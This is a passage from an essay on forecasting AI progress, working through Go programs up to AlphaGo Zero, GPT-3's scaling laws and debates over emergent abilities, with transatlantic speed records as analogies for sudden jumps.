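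Much of the later progress came from a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A chess program looks ahead and scores the positions it reaches, but nobody could write a good scoring rule for Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explain how programs managed without one. The program picks a line of play to examine, finishes the game with random moves for both sides, and records who won. It repeats this many times, mostly on moves that have often led to wins, while also trying some it has barely explored. It then usually plays the move with the most wins. The simplest version requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

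The new search also let programs benefit from bigger computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had done little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, but tree search could divide its work among many processors. The table shows some of the main results from the same site's list of public matches between programs and people.

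| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | Won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 stones, then 4 | Won both games |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | Won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 3 stones | Lost |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | 4 stones, then 5, then 6 | Lost twice, then won |

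The handicap fell by five stones in less than four years and then stopped falling. Few people predicted the pause. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), which refers to a popular Go server, one player recalled that many had expected programs to stall soon after reaching the dan ranks, "but it just hasn't happened". The player wrote this in March 2012, the month Zen won with four stones, and programs still needed about four nearly four years later.

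These are single games on very different hardware. MoGo's 2008 win used a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores. That December, according to computer-go.info, Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap while running on an eight-core PC.

### Neural networks arrive in Go

In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a convolutional network to predict professional Go players' moves. It beat an older program, GNU Go, in 86% of games without looking ahead. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MIT Technology Review ran a headline that month saying neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. Soon afterward, another group, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who later led the work on AlphaGo, published a network that predicted human players' moves 55% of the time.

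*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Facebook's Go program, darkforest. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), Tian and Zhu did most of the work, starting in May 2015. They put a first version on the KGS Go server at the end of August, and it settled at about 1 dan. Within a few months, two successors reached 2 dan and 3 dan, still without search. After Tian and Zhu added tree search, the program held 5 dan, level with the best commercial programs. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its makers had also added neural networks.

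The best programs made little progress for almost four years, then improved in a burst at the very end. But networks that played without search had been improving much faster. Tian and Zhu put Clark and Storkey's network at 4 or 5 kyu, so the move to 3 dan was a gain of six or seven grades in about a year, when the usual rate was one grade a year. This trend was untracked, much like the one behind AlexNet. Forecasters had good reasons not to extend it very far, because it had few data points, the 2014 rank was an estimate from games against other programs, and it is easier to catch up with existing programs than to pass them.

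### Forecasts of when a program would win

The forecasts in the table were not all about exactly the same event. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was asked about a win without a handicap, and Michael Bowling about superhuman play. The two calculated dates come from applying Grace's rate of one stone a year to the handicap record, assuming, as computer-go.info does, that a four-stone handicap is really worth three and a half.

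| Forecast | When | Basis | Date for matching the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Past progress of programs | 2015 |
| One stone a year from Zen's win | March 2012 | Trend line | Late 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling | Early 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |
| One stone a year from the latest results | December 2015 | Trend line | Mid-2019 |

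Coulom told Wired that it would take "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. He had created the first successful program to use Monte Carlo tree search, so his opinion carried weight. He was speaking two years into the pause and may have expected it to continue. By contrast, Yamashita made his forecast while programs were gaining more than a stone a year. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have adjusted his calculations because of the slowdown if he had redone them in early 2015, before the last burst of progress.

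The pause makes the size of AlphaGo's jump uncertain. Compared with the trend as it stood in 2012, the win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a few months late. Compared with a trend of one stone a year starting in December 2015, it was a little over three years early. The average pace since August 2008, including the pause, was about 0.7 stones a year. At that pace the win would have come in early 2021, so it was about five years early. All of these figures are well short of the ten years in DeepMind's announcement.

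That announcement was also about beating "one of the world's elite group of Go professionals", and Fan Hui was not quite in that group. A post in the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016) put him at about 539th in the world and suggested that even that ranking might be too high. The October 2015 match was strong evidence that a win over an elite player was close, but that win came five months later.

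### Comparing programs on equal hardware

Brundage argued that people had to correct for AlphaGo's hardware, data and team size before they could judge how much better its methods were. He started with a DeepMind chart that showed AlphaGo far above Crazy Stone and Zen, and looked up the hardware each program had used.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | None | High amateur |
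| Darkforest with search, largest version | 8 | 64 | 5 dan on KGS |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 | Rated about 2,200, slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen |
| AlphaGo, standard single machine | 48 | 8 | Won 499 of 500 games against other programs |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | Won 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | Rated well over 3,000 |

The smallest AlphaGo was little better than its predecessors, and Brundage thought the newest Zen might even have been stronger. Running the same method on more hardware raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 800 points, from amateur to professional level. Computing time may also have mattered in the match against Fan Hui, who lost all five formal games but won two of the five informal ones, in which both sides had less time to think.

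A forecaster who knew the earlier research could have predicted roughly this gain. In the experiments Grace collected, each doubling of computation had added around 100 Elo points to a Go program, with the gain shrinking as the program got stronger. From 1 GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, and from 48 CPUs to 1,920 is just over five, so the rule implies a gain of 500 to 800 points. In DeepMind's paper, one stone is worth about 230 points, so at one stone a year, 800 points is about three and a half years of progress. The old trend already included ordinary hardware improvements, so the forecaster should correct only for the part of AlphaGo's hardware that went beyond them.

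The comparison with the smallest version probably gives hardware too much credit, though. AlphaGo was designed to run large neural networks on GPUs, and with only one it could consult them far less often. The standard single machine had eight, against 64 for the largest darkforest. Yet Silver and Hassabis report that this version lost only one of 500 games to leading programs, and still beat them when it gave them four free moves. By computer-go.info's conversion, it was therefore at least three and a half stones stronger, which is more than three years of progress on hardware that a small team could have afforded. (Its opponents did not include the newest Zen or darkforest, which would have reduced the lead somewhat.)

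### Data and people

AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves in games between strong human players on KGS. Brundage suspected that this collection had helped, but had not checked what other programs used. The correction for data is small. Tian and Zhu trained on about 170,000 games from the same server and did just as well with a collection of professional games half that size. Their network correctly predicted 57% of human moves, the same as AlphaGo's. Silver and Hassabis had compared their 57% with a previous record of 44%, which makes the advance look much bigger than it was by the end of 2015.

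Team size is harder to correct for. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go. Individuals or pairs had written Crazy Stone, Zen and most of the other leading programs in Grace's list, and university groups had written the rest. Brundage reasoned that we should expect progress when a large team of very able people works on a problem, and so be somewhat less impressed by it. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari system to Go unchanged.

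Adjusting the trend for effort is reasonable, but nobody knows how many Elo points a year of an expert's work adds, so a forecaster can make the adjustment as large as she likes. She could then explain away almost any result by pointing to the effort behind it. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand how much faster she would expect a team of twenty to improve a Go program.

### The match against Lee Sedol

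Opinion was divided on whether AlphaGo could beat a player of Lee Sedol's strength. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Stuart Russell pointed out that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui, but he was not confident that humans would stay ahead much longer. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach.

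Brundage made a projection the day before the match. DeepMind had rated versions of AlphaGo when each had two seconds to think about a move. He extended the relationship between hardware and rating to about five minutes a move, which is 150 times as much computation, or about seven doublings. This gave a rating of roughly 3,500, close to Lee's level. He assumed that extra computation would keep helping as much as before, which he admitted might be wrong. But DeepMind had also spent five months improving the program, so he gave it a very good chance of winning.

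AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time, so the result is consistent with the projection but more likely if AlphaGo was stronger. The score can't show how much of AlphaGo's strength came from longer thinking and how much from the five months of improvements.

### Smooth inputs and sudden results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very suddenly, draws a different lesson from AlphaGo. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. Nearly everything in AlphaGo already existed, including tree search, convolutional networks and the hardware to run them. He argues that anyone can list these precursors and call the technology incremental,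 but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A forecaster who sees research improving in small steps therefore can't assume that performance will also improve in small steps.

Darkforest is a good example of this. Tian and Zhu trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one, and made several smaller changes. It predicted human moves only two percentage points more accurately than the earlier network, which had reached 55%. But it won 73% of its games against the program Pachi at a demanding setting, where the earlier network had won 11%. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 530 points, or more than two years of progress. This may be because a few critical moves decide a game of Go, so a small change in average accuracy can have a large effect on results.

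The argument's logic is sound, and it rules out a common shortcut. But a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often small technical steps produce large jumps. Some of its force also depends on how far the result broke from the trend. When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky followed the company's own figure and said the win came at least a decade ahead of the trend. The handicap record supports a lead of three to five years for the win over Lee Sedol, and less for the win over Fan Hui.

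Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky that rapid progress in Go was possible because people had invested so little in it. A team with a large budget could make improvements that nobody had yet paid for. Christiano expects that companies will be spending enormous sums on the most valuable AI systems well before those systems transform the economy, so there should be fewer cheap improvements left to make all at once. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive system may be a research prototype, closer to the Wright brothers' aeroplane than to the product of a mature industry. (They disagreed in much the same way about language models such as GPT-3.)

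Christiano's explanation of what happened in Go is convincing, but it helps a forecaster only if she can predict the investment. A trend line corrected for effort predicts what will happen if effort stays the same, and she needs a forecast that allows for effort changing. In January 2014, a forecaster might have expected a win in 2021 if small teams carried on alone, or two years after a large company joined them. If she thought there was a 20% chance each year that one would join, she should have given a 20% chance to a win by the end of 2016 and 36% to one by the end of 2017. The small teams' trend line would have led her to give almost no chance to either.

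Neglecting a task can also make the eventual jump in performance bigger. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, better hardware alone might have taken the same methods from amateur to superhuman level in one jump. A long period with little progress on a task that few people are working on is therefore weak evidence that the task is hard.

Issawiki asks whether progress was also sudden inside DeepMind. If the team's private versions had improved a little every week, AlphaGo was part of a steady trend that only looked like a jump to outsiders, who weren't tracking it. If one design change produced most of the gain, AlphaGo is a much better example for Yudkowsky. Ratings for the team's early versions and failed designs would help settle the question.

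### AlphaGo Zero as the next test

Before the match with Lee, Brundage had said that if a program could reach comparable strength by playing only against itself, people should raise their estimate of how general and scalable these methods were. In May 2017 an improved AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points.

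Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. By his account, Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger than its predecessors. It also had a simpler design, came from a single laboratory, and passed human level after three days of training. It needed only four of Google's specialised AI chips to play, though training took far more. These results greatly weaken the idea that AlphaGo's strength came mainly from a huge cluster or from human data.

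Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool, and that he had never claimed researchers had found them all. He still expected that a system with broad abilities would need a complicated combination of many tools. Yudkowsky conceded that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such rapid progress. The result can still favour his view, but only to the extent that it was even less probable on Hanson's. If the probabilities were 5% and 2%, for example, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5, which would justify a modest update.

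The result also led Christiano to raise his estimate of the jump. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 Elo points above the best programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and a little more because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences between very strong programs. These corrections left seven to nine years, though his overall best guess was about ten. He therefore thought that AlphaGo beat the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule, but that its successors then moved far above the trend.

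Other programs followed, which suggests that the rate of progress changed across the whole field. In the months after DeepMind published its methods, Zen beat 9-dan professionals with a three-stone handicap and then with a two-stone handicap. Later in 2016 it won one of three even games against Chikun Cho, who had beaten Crazy Stone the year before while giving it three stones. Zen ran on 44 processor cores and four graphics cards for that match, according to computer-go.info. In July 2017 it won both of its even games against another 9-dan professional, Chun-Hsun Chou. Zen had gained three and a half stones in about a year and a half, on one ordinary server for at least part of that time. A small team could now use a method that had taken a large team to find.

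### What a forecaster should have believed in December 2015

A well-informed forecaster in December 2015 knew that programs had needed a four-stone handicap for nearly four years. She also knew that neural networks had gained six or seven grades in a year, that Facebook had a team working on Go, and that Silver and Huang had published a Go network. Brundage reports that experts on game AI had agreed about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. She did not know that AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui.

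She could have combined this evidence by considering three possibilities for the next few years. The probabilities are illustrative, but she could have defended them at the time.

| What happens next | Probability | Chance of a win over a top professional by the end of 2016 | By the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs improve at the old pace | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Neural networks speed up the small teams | 45% | 10% | 60% |
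| A large company makes a serious attempt | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Overall | | 17% | 53% |

Her median date would have been 2018, between Bowling's limit of 2020 and the date Yamashita had calculated. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol would have been early, but well within the range she considered possible.

In January 2016 she learned of the 5–0 win over Fan Hui. If a win over a top professional was coming that year, she had perhaps a 50% chance of having already heard of a result like this. If not, the chance was more like 3%. The likelihood ratio is about 17, which raises her probability of a win by the end of 2016 from 17% to 77% and brings her median date forward by about two years.

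A forecaster who had relied on the ten-year figure might have given a 2% chance to a computer win in 2016. The same likelihood ratio would have raised her estimate to only about 25%. An increase of more than twelvefold would probably have felt like a dramatic change of mind, but she would still have expected Lee Sedol to win in March.

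## GPT-3 and the choice of what to measure

Forecasters of chess and Go disagreed about how fast programs were improving, but they agreed on measuring playing strength. There was no agreed measure for language models when OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020. The model was close to the earlier trend on one measure but seemed to be a sudden jump on others.

### What OpenAI showed in May 2020

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Its size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Microsoft's Turing-NLG had set the previous record for a comparable design three months earlier, with 17 billion.

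Earlier models usually needed extra training on thousands of examples before they could do a particular task well. With GPT-3, a user could instead put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new problem, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Using this method, called few-shot learning, GPT-3 translated sentences, unscrambled words and added three-digit numbers. It still did badly on some tests, including ANLI, whose questions people had written to fool language models.

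GPT-3's results on one test, LAMBADA, depended heavily on how the team posed the task. The model has to understand a whole paragraph to supply its last word. The previous record was 68.0%. Doubling model size had recently added only 1.5 points, and some researchers had concluded that building much larger models was not the way to make progress. At 1.5 points per doubling, a model ten times the size of Turing-NLG should have scored about 73%.

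On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them. The previous record was 68%. A version of GPT-3 with just 2.7 billion parameters also beat that record when it saw examples, so part of the gain came from the new way of prompting. Size still mattered, because the examples made the smallest model less accurate.

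### Perplexity and scaling laws

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The typical probability (the geometric mean) is 1/4, and the perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. The model is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5. OpenAI's GPT-2 had held the previous record for a model without special training on that collection, at 35.8. The typical probability of the correct word therefore rose from 2.8% to 4.9%.

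Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts the loss of larger ones. The GPT-3 team's version is

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation used in training, in units of a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Brown and colleagues extended the earlier trend to a hundred times more computation and found at most a slight departure from it.

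GPT-3 was on trend when plotted against computation but early when plotted against time. During the 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one participant charted past Penn Treebank results and judged that ordinary progress would have taken another one or two years to reach GPT-3's score. Together, the two charts indicate that OpenAI's methods worked about as well as expected for the amount of computation, but that OpenAI used that much computation sooner than expected.

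### The dispute over which measure counts

Christiano said that GPT-3 fitted his expectations far better than Yudkowsky's. He thought it was interesting because the trends had continued when pessimists had expected, based on weak arguments, that they would break. He looked at scores on individual tasks as well as perplexity, and offered to predict benchmark results or revenue from trend lines.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that however far a forecaster extended the perplexity line, she couldn't use it to predict when models would start to learn from examples, write useful programs or break into computers. In 2020 he had asked whether anyone had predicted, with numbers, that such abilities would appear at GPT-3's size, and he knew of nobody who had.

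Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains why perplexity can hide an ability. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random makes a mistake any reader would notice. Yet compared with a model that always gets the pronoun right, it loses only one bit over about 70 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors of reasoning are rarer still, so a model could stop making many of them while its perplexity barely changed.

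(The change in loss was even smaller than Branwen thought. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he had calculated GPT-2's figure with logarithms to base 2 and GPT-3's with natural logarithms. In the same units the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter.)

Someone with a chart of chess ratings could draw a horizontal line at the world champion's rating and see when programs would cross it. As Branwen's objection implies, nobody knew where to draw the lines for "can write a working program" or "can hold a job" on a chart of language models' perplexity. That doesn't mean progress broke from its trend, and researchers can sometimes find out where a line belongs. When Google tested versions of a chatbot, human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost in a straight line as perplexity improved.

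Yudkowsky wanted predictions of milestones and headlines, which he thought mattered more than smooth charts. Christiano's side asked him to name a measurable ability that would jump, and bet on it. That request was fair, because if someone claims sudden jumps only in abilities nobody has measured, a forecaster has to wonder whether those jumps would still look sudden once measured.

Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought a model could be unremarkable in perplexity and still be a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. But he doubted that GPT-3 was a jump in any of these, because it seemed to continue the trend of the earlier GPT models, including the trend in investment.

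Kokotajlo's standard is the right way to judge whether a result is important, but a forecaster who adopts it should name the important abilities in advance. Brown and colleagues' summary chart alone averages 42 benchmarks, so a forecaster who chooses after seeing the scores could easily pick one with a striking result and call it important.

Others thought the jump was in spending and model size. In their view, OpenAI saw that it could put far more computation into a language model than anyone else had, and so got up to two years ahead, much as DeepMind had done in Go. Brown and colleagues list model sizes that allow a rough check. The largest models grew from about 100 million parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, or tenfold every nine months. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in November 2020, so GPT-3 was about six months early.

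Later events fit a jump by one company better than a faster pace for everyone. By late October 2020, according to Branwen, no other comparable model had exceeded even 17 billion parameters. The cost, which he put at around $5 million, was hardly prohibitive, and GPT-3 had needed only about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero.

### How steady progress can produce sudden scores

Many useful tasks take several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes a ten-step task with probability p^10. In the table, each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before.

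| Model | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| Second | 0.80 | 11% |
| Third | 0.90 | 35% |
| Fourth | 0.95 | 60% |
| Fifth | 0.975 | 78% |

Anyone who sees only the last column will think the first model can't do the task and the third and fourth made great leaps. On a test of 100 tasks, the first model has a 55% chance of completing none, which would give it the same score as a model with no ability.

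A forecaster who understands the task can take the tenth root of the second model's 11% score and get 0.80. If she knows that mistakes have been halving, she can forecast 0.90 for the next model, and therefore a score of 35%.

GPT-3's arithmetic shows the same effect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects results from earlier work in which a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and GPT-3 gets 80%. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts only about 32% for GPT-3.

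Suppose the model has to get three digits right independently. The scores then correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the first two predicts 96% per digit for GPT-3, which means it would get 88% of whole sums right, much closer to the actual 80%. This calculation is generous to the forecaster, because it uses hindsight, a crude model of addition and only two earlier results. Outsiders also couldn't have made this forecast in advance, because OpenAI published the small models' scores in the same paper as GPT-3's.

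### The "mirage" paper and later replies

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 examples.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such abilities might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. They re-examined the GPT-3 family's arithmetic, replacing the usual all-or-nothing score with one that counts how many pieces of the answer would have to change to make it correct. With this partial credit, the jumps became fairly smooth curves. They also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above zero when tested on more questions.

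Berti and colleagues object that partial credit may measure the wrong thing. If a model gives 4237 + 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that some of the smoother curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. A few tasks, including one kind of translation, had already shown jumps even with partial credit.

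Later experiments have made the picture more complicated:

- Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and found that performance on some benchmarks stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose quickly. The jump remained when they scored the probability given to the right answer.
- Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump on any of them.
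- Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models of each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some runs learned it and others failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but any single run either had the ability or mostly lacked it.

The last experiment may explain much of the disagreement. Companies usually train only one flagship model of a given size, so the public sees only one of the results that training could have produced. Progress across a series of such models may therefore look smooth or sudden partly by luck. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

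A forecaster can use the mirage argument without accepting that sudden abilities are unreal. A customer who needs correct sums gains almost nothing from a model that gets most digits right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the better guide to usefulness. The smoother score gives earlier warning, so the forecaster should predict that score first and then convert the prediction into the score that matters, as in the ten-step example. Perplexity is a risky choice of smooth score, because Berti and colleagues also report a case in which two models with the same perplexity had very different abilities.

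### Finnveden's extrapolations

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), written a few months after GPT-3 appeared, Lukas Finnveden tried to connect loss to abilities. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result, grouped them into eleven categories, and plotted each category against the models' loss. He then used scaling laws to estimate how much computation a future model would need to reach a lower loss, and extended the curves to estimate its likely scores.

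GPT-3's performance was in line with the trend across smaller models. OpenAI's chart of average scores showed few-shot performance accelerating towards the largest model, but ten of its benchmarks tested arithmetic, while the average category had between four and five benchmarks. When Finnveden gave every category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared.

Arithmetic and unscrambling words were real exceptions, where performance didn't improve at first and then improved very quickly. He suspected that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. Branwen blamed the fact that GPT-3 receives text in fragments that hide individual letters and digits. If either explanation is right, the jumps are weak evidence that broader abilities will arrive suddenly.

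Finnveden became less worried about big surprises from scale alone, and less inclined to expect progress to stop. He still thought a sudden increase in spending could cause a sudden increase in performance, and that GPT-3 was arguably an example. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more computation, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought such scores were more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times more, and expected better hardware and software to bring the cost of that much computation down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

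Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, gave the forecast its first test in April 2022. Finnveden reported in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) that the model's average score matched the trend. It did better than predicted on one set of language-understanding tests and worse on factual questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. He didn't consider this a clear success, because the weights in the average were arbitrary and two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend. New research had also shown that developers could get better performance from a given amount of computation than the scaling laws he relied on implied.

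He checked again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took about 60 times as much computation as training GPT-3. OpenAI had published results on only four of his benchmarks. The average was again on trend, with one score above the curve, two below it and one close to it. He had expected GPT-4 to do a little better.

Other data support his view that averages are easier to predict than single abilities. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes and a 100,000-fold range of computation, and finds a fairly smooth S-curve for overall performance on two large benchmark collections.

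Finnveden's forecasts held up well for the benchmarks they covered. But scores on those benchmarks were close to the maximum by the time of GPT-4, and he had warned in 2022 that harder tests would be more informative. His curves were also little help in judging which jobs the models could do, since he had to guess how benchmark scores related to useful work.

### Which forecasters learned most

A result exactly on trend can justify a large update if the forecaster had doubted that the trend would last. Results from earlier large models, for example, had made Branwen think that the curves were starting to bend and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters.

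Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gave the trend a 50% chance of continuing. She thought a result like GPT-3's had an 80% chance of appearing if the trend was going to continue and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Seeing the result should raise her confidence in the trend from 50% to about 89%. Someone who started at 90% would rise only to about 99%. Branwen and Christiano could therefore disagree about how surprising GPT-3 was without either of them misreading it.

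GPT-3 had real flaws, but people who judged it only as a single product tended to miss the more important evidence that performance had kept improving at a predictable rate and that a model a hundred times larger was affordable. By Branwen's account, many researchers at first scoffed at a model that was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but brought only moderate gains on benchmarks.

A later sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't, and that little would come of their improved abstract reasoning. Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 later answered 87.7% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, more than human experts did. New training methods contributed to that result, so it doesn't refute the essay's claim about size alone. But anyone who treated GPT-3's weaknesses as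 lasting limits would have forecast far too little progress.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) shows what Branwen gained by updating on scaling. Two years after GPT-3, he found that the scaling curves had not bent and that several laboratories had built their own large models. He expected companies to stop adding parameters for a while and to train models of PaLM's size more fully. He also forecast further large gains from getting models to reason in steps. He suggested that the next surprise might come in mathematics, because automated theorem proving seemed close to a sudden improvement.

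His record was much weaker on what companies would do. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start a race to build larger models. In 2022 he predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out that November, and its popularity pushed them to do so. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. Some of his technical forecasts also remained unproven, such as his expectation that very large vision models would stop being fooled by images designed to trick them.

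Branwen graded most of these predictions himself, and people remember his essay partly because scaling succeeded. Even so, the forecasters who updated on scaling seem to have learned more than those who updated on the single model. They had reason to expect the next model to be better and could estimate roughly how much better on average, but they couldn't tell which abilities it would have or when the public could use them. Branwen expected most of the advances people were imagining to happen within 10 to 20 years, but he warned that most would not happen within two, often for mundane reasons such as a key employee leaving.

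## Telling a lasting break from a trend nobody was tracking

GPT-3 looked less sudden once forecasters plotted it against the computation used to train it. When nobody has plotted the underlying trend, a result can look far more sudden than it was. This happened twice with records for crossing the Atlantic.

### Two records that had to wait for range

For about eighty years, ocean liners crossed the Atlantic in slightly less time every few years. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) measures this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

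Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but the first ones flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing requires a range of about 1,600 miles. A plane's speed didn't count towards the record until it had that range. When one did, the record reflected sixteen years of gains in speed all at once, which Grace thinks explains the jump. She points out that the Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

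The jump in crossing speed was bigger because planes kept getting faster before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts' figures imply that liners were gaining about a fifth of a knot a year. If planes' speed rose by a constant percentage each year from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 knots in 1919, it would have been about 52 knots in 1911, and a crossing then would have been roughly 120 years ahead of the liners' trend.

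Someone who charted both range and speed could have anticipated the record. The range chart would have given a rough date for the first crossing, and the speed chart would have shown how much faster it would be than crossing by ship. The date would still have been uncertain, partly because the Daily Mail suspended its large cash prize for the flight during the First World War.

The other jump came in August 1957, when the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7. It travelled at about 10,000 knots, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts as a jump of about 500 years in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. By Grace's rough calculation, the trip from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

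A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed. On a flat Earth without air,

maximum range = (launch speed)² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, the missile must leave at about 5 kilometres a second. At the best launch angle, its speed over the ground is then about 7,000 knots, the minimum that Grace gives. In 1945 the record for crossing the Atlantic by aeroplane was only 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s therefore had to beat the record many times over, and anyone who knew that rockets were improving faster than planes could have predicted a huge jump.

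Both predictions are easier to make with hindsight. A forecaster in 1910 would have had to think of comparing planes with ships, and might also have charted several other inventions that never crossed an ocean.

A forecaster can still check how much of a jump could be due to missing records. AI Impacts found no transatlantic speed records for the fifteen years before Concorde's in 1973, so steady progress might have gone unrecorded. In 1979, an airliner from 1965 set a subsonic speed record. Even if a plane had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead of the trend, so a missing record of that kind couldn't explain the jump.

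### What outsiders can't see in AI

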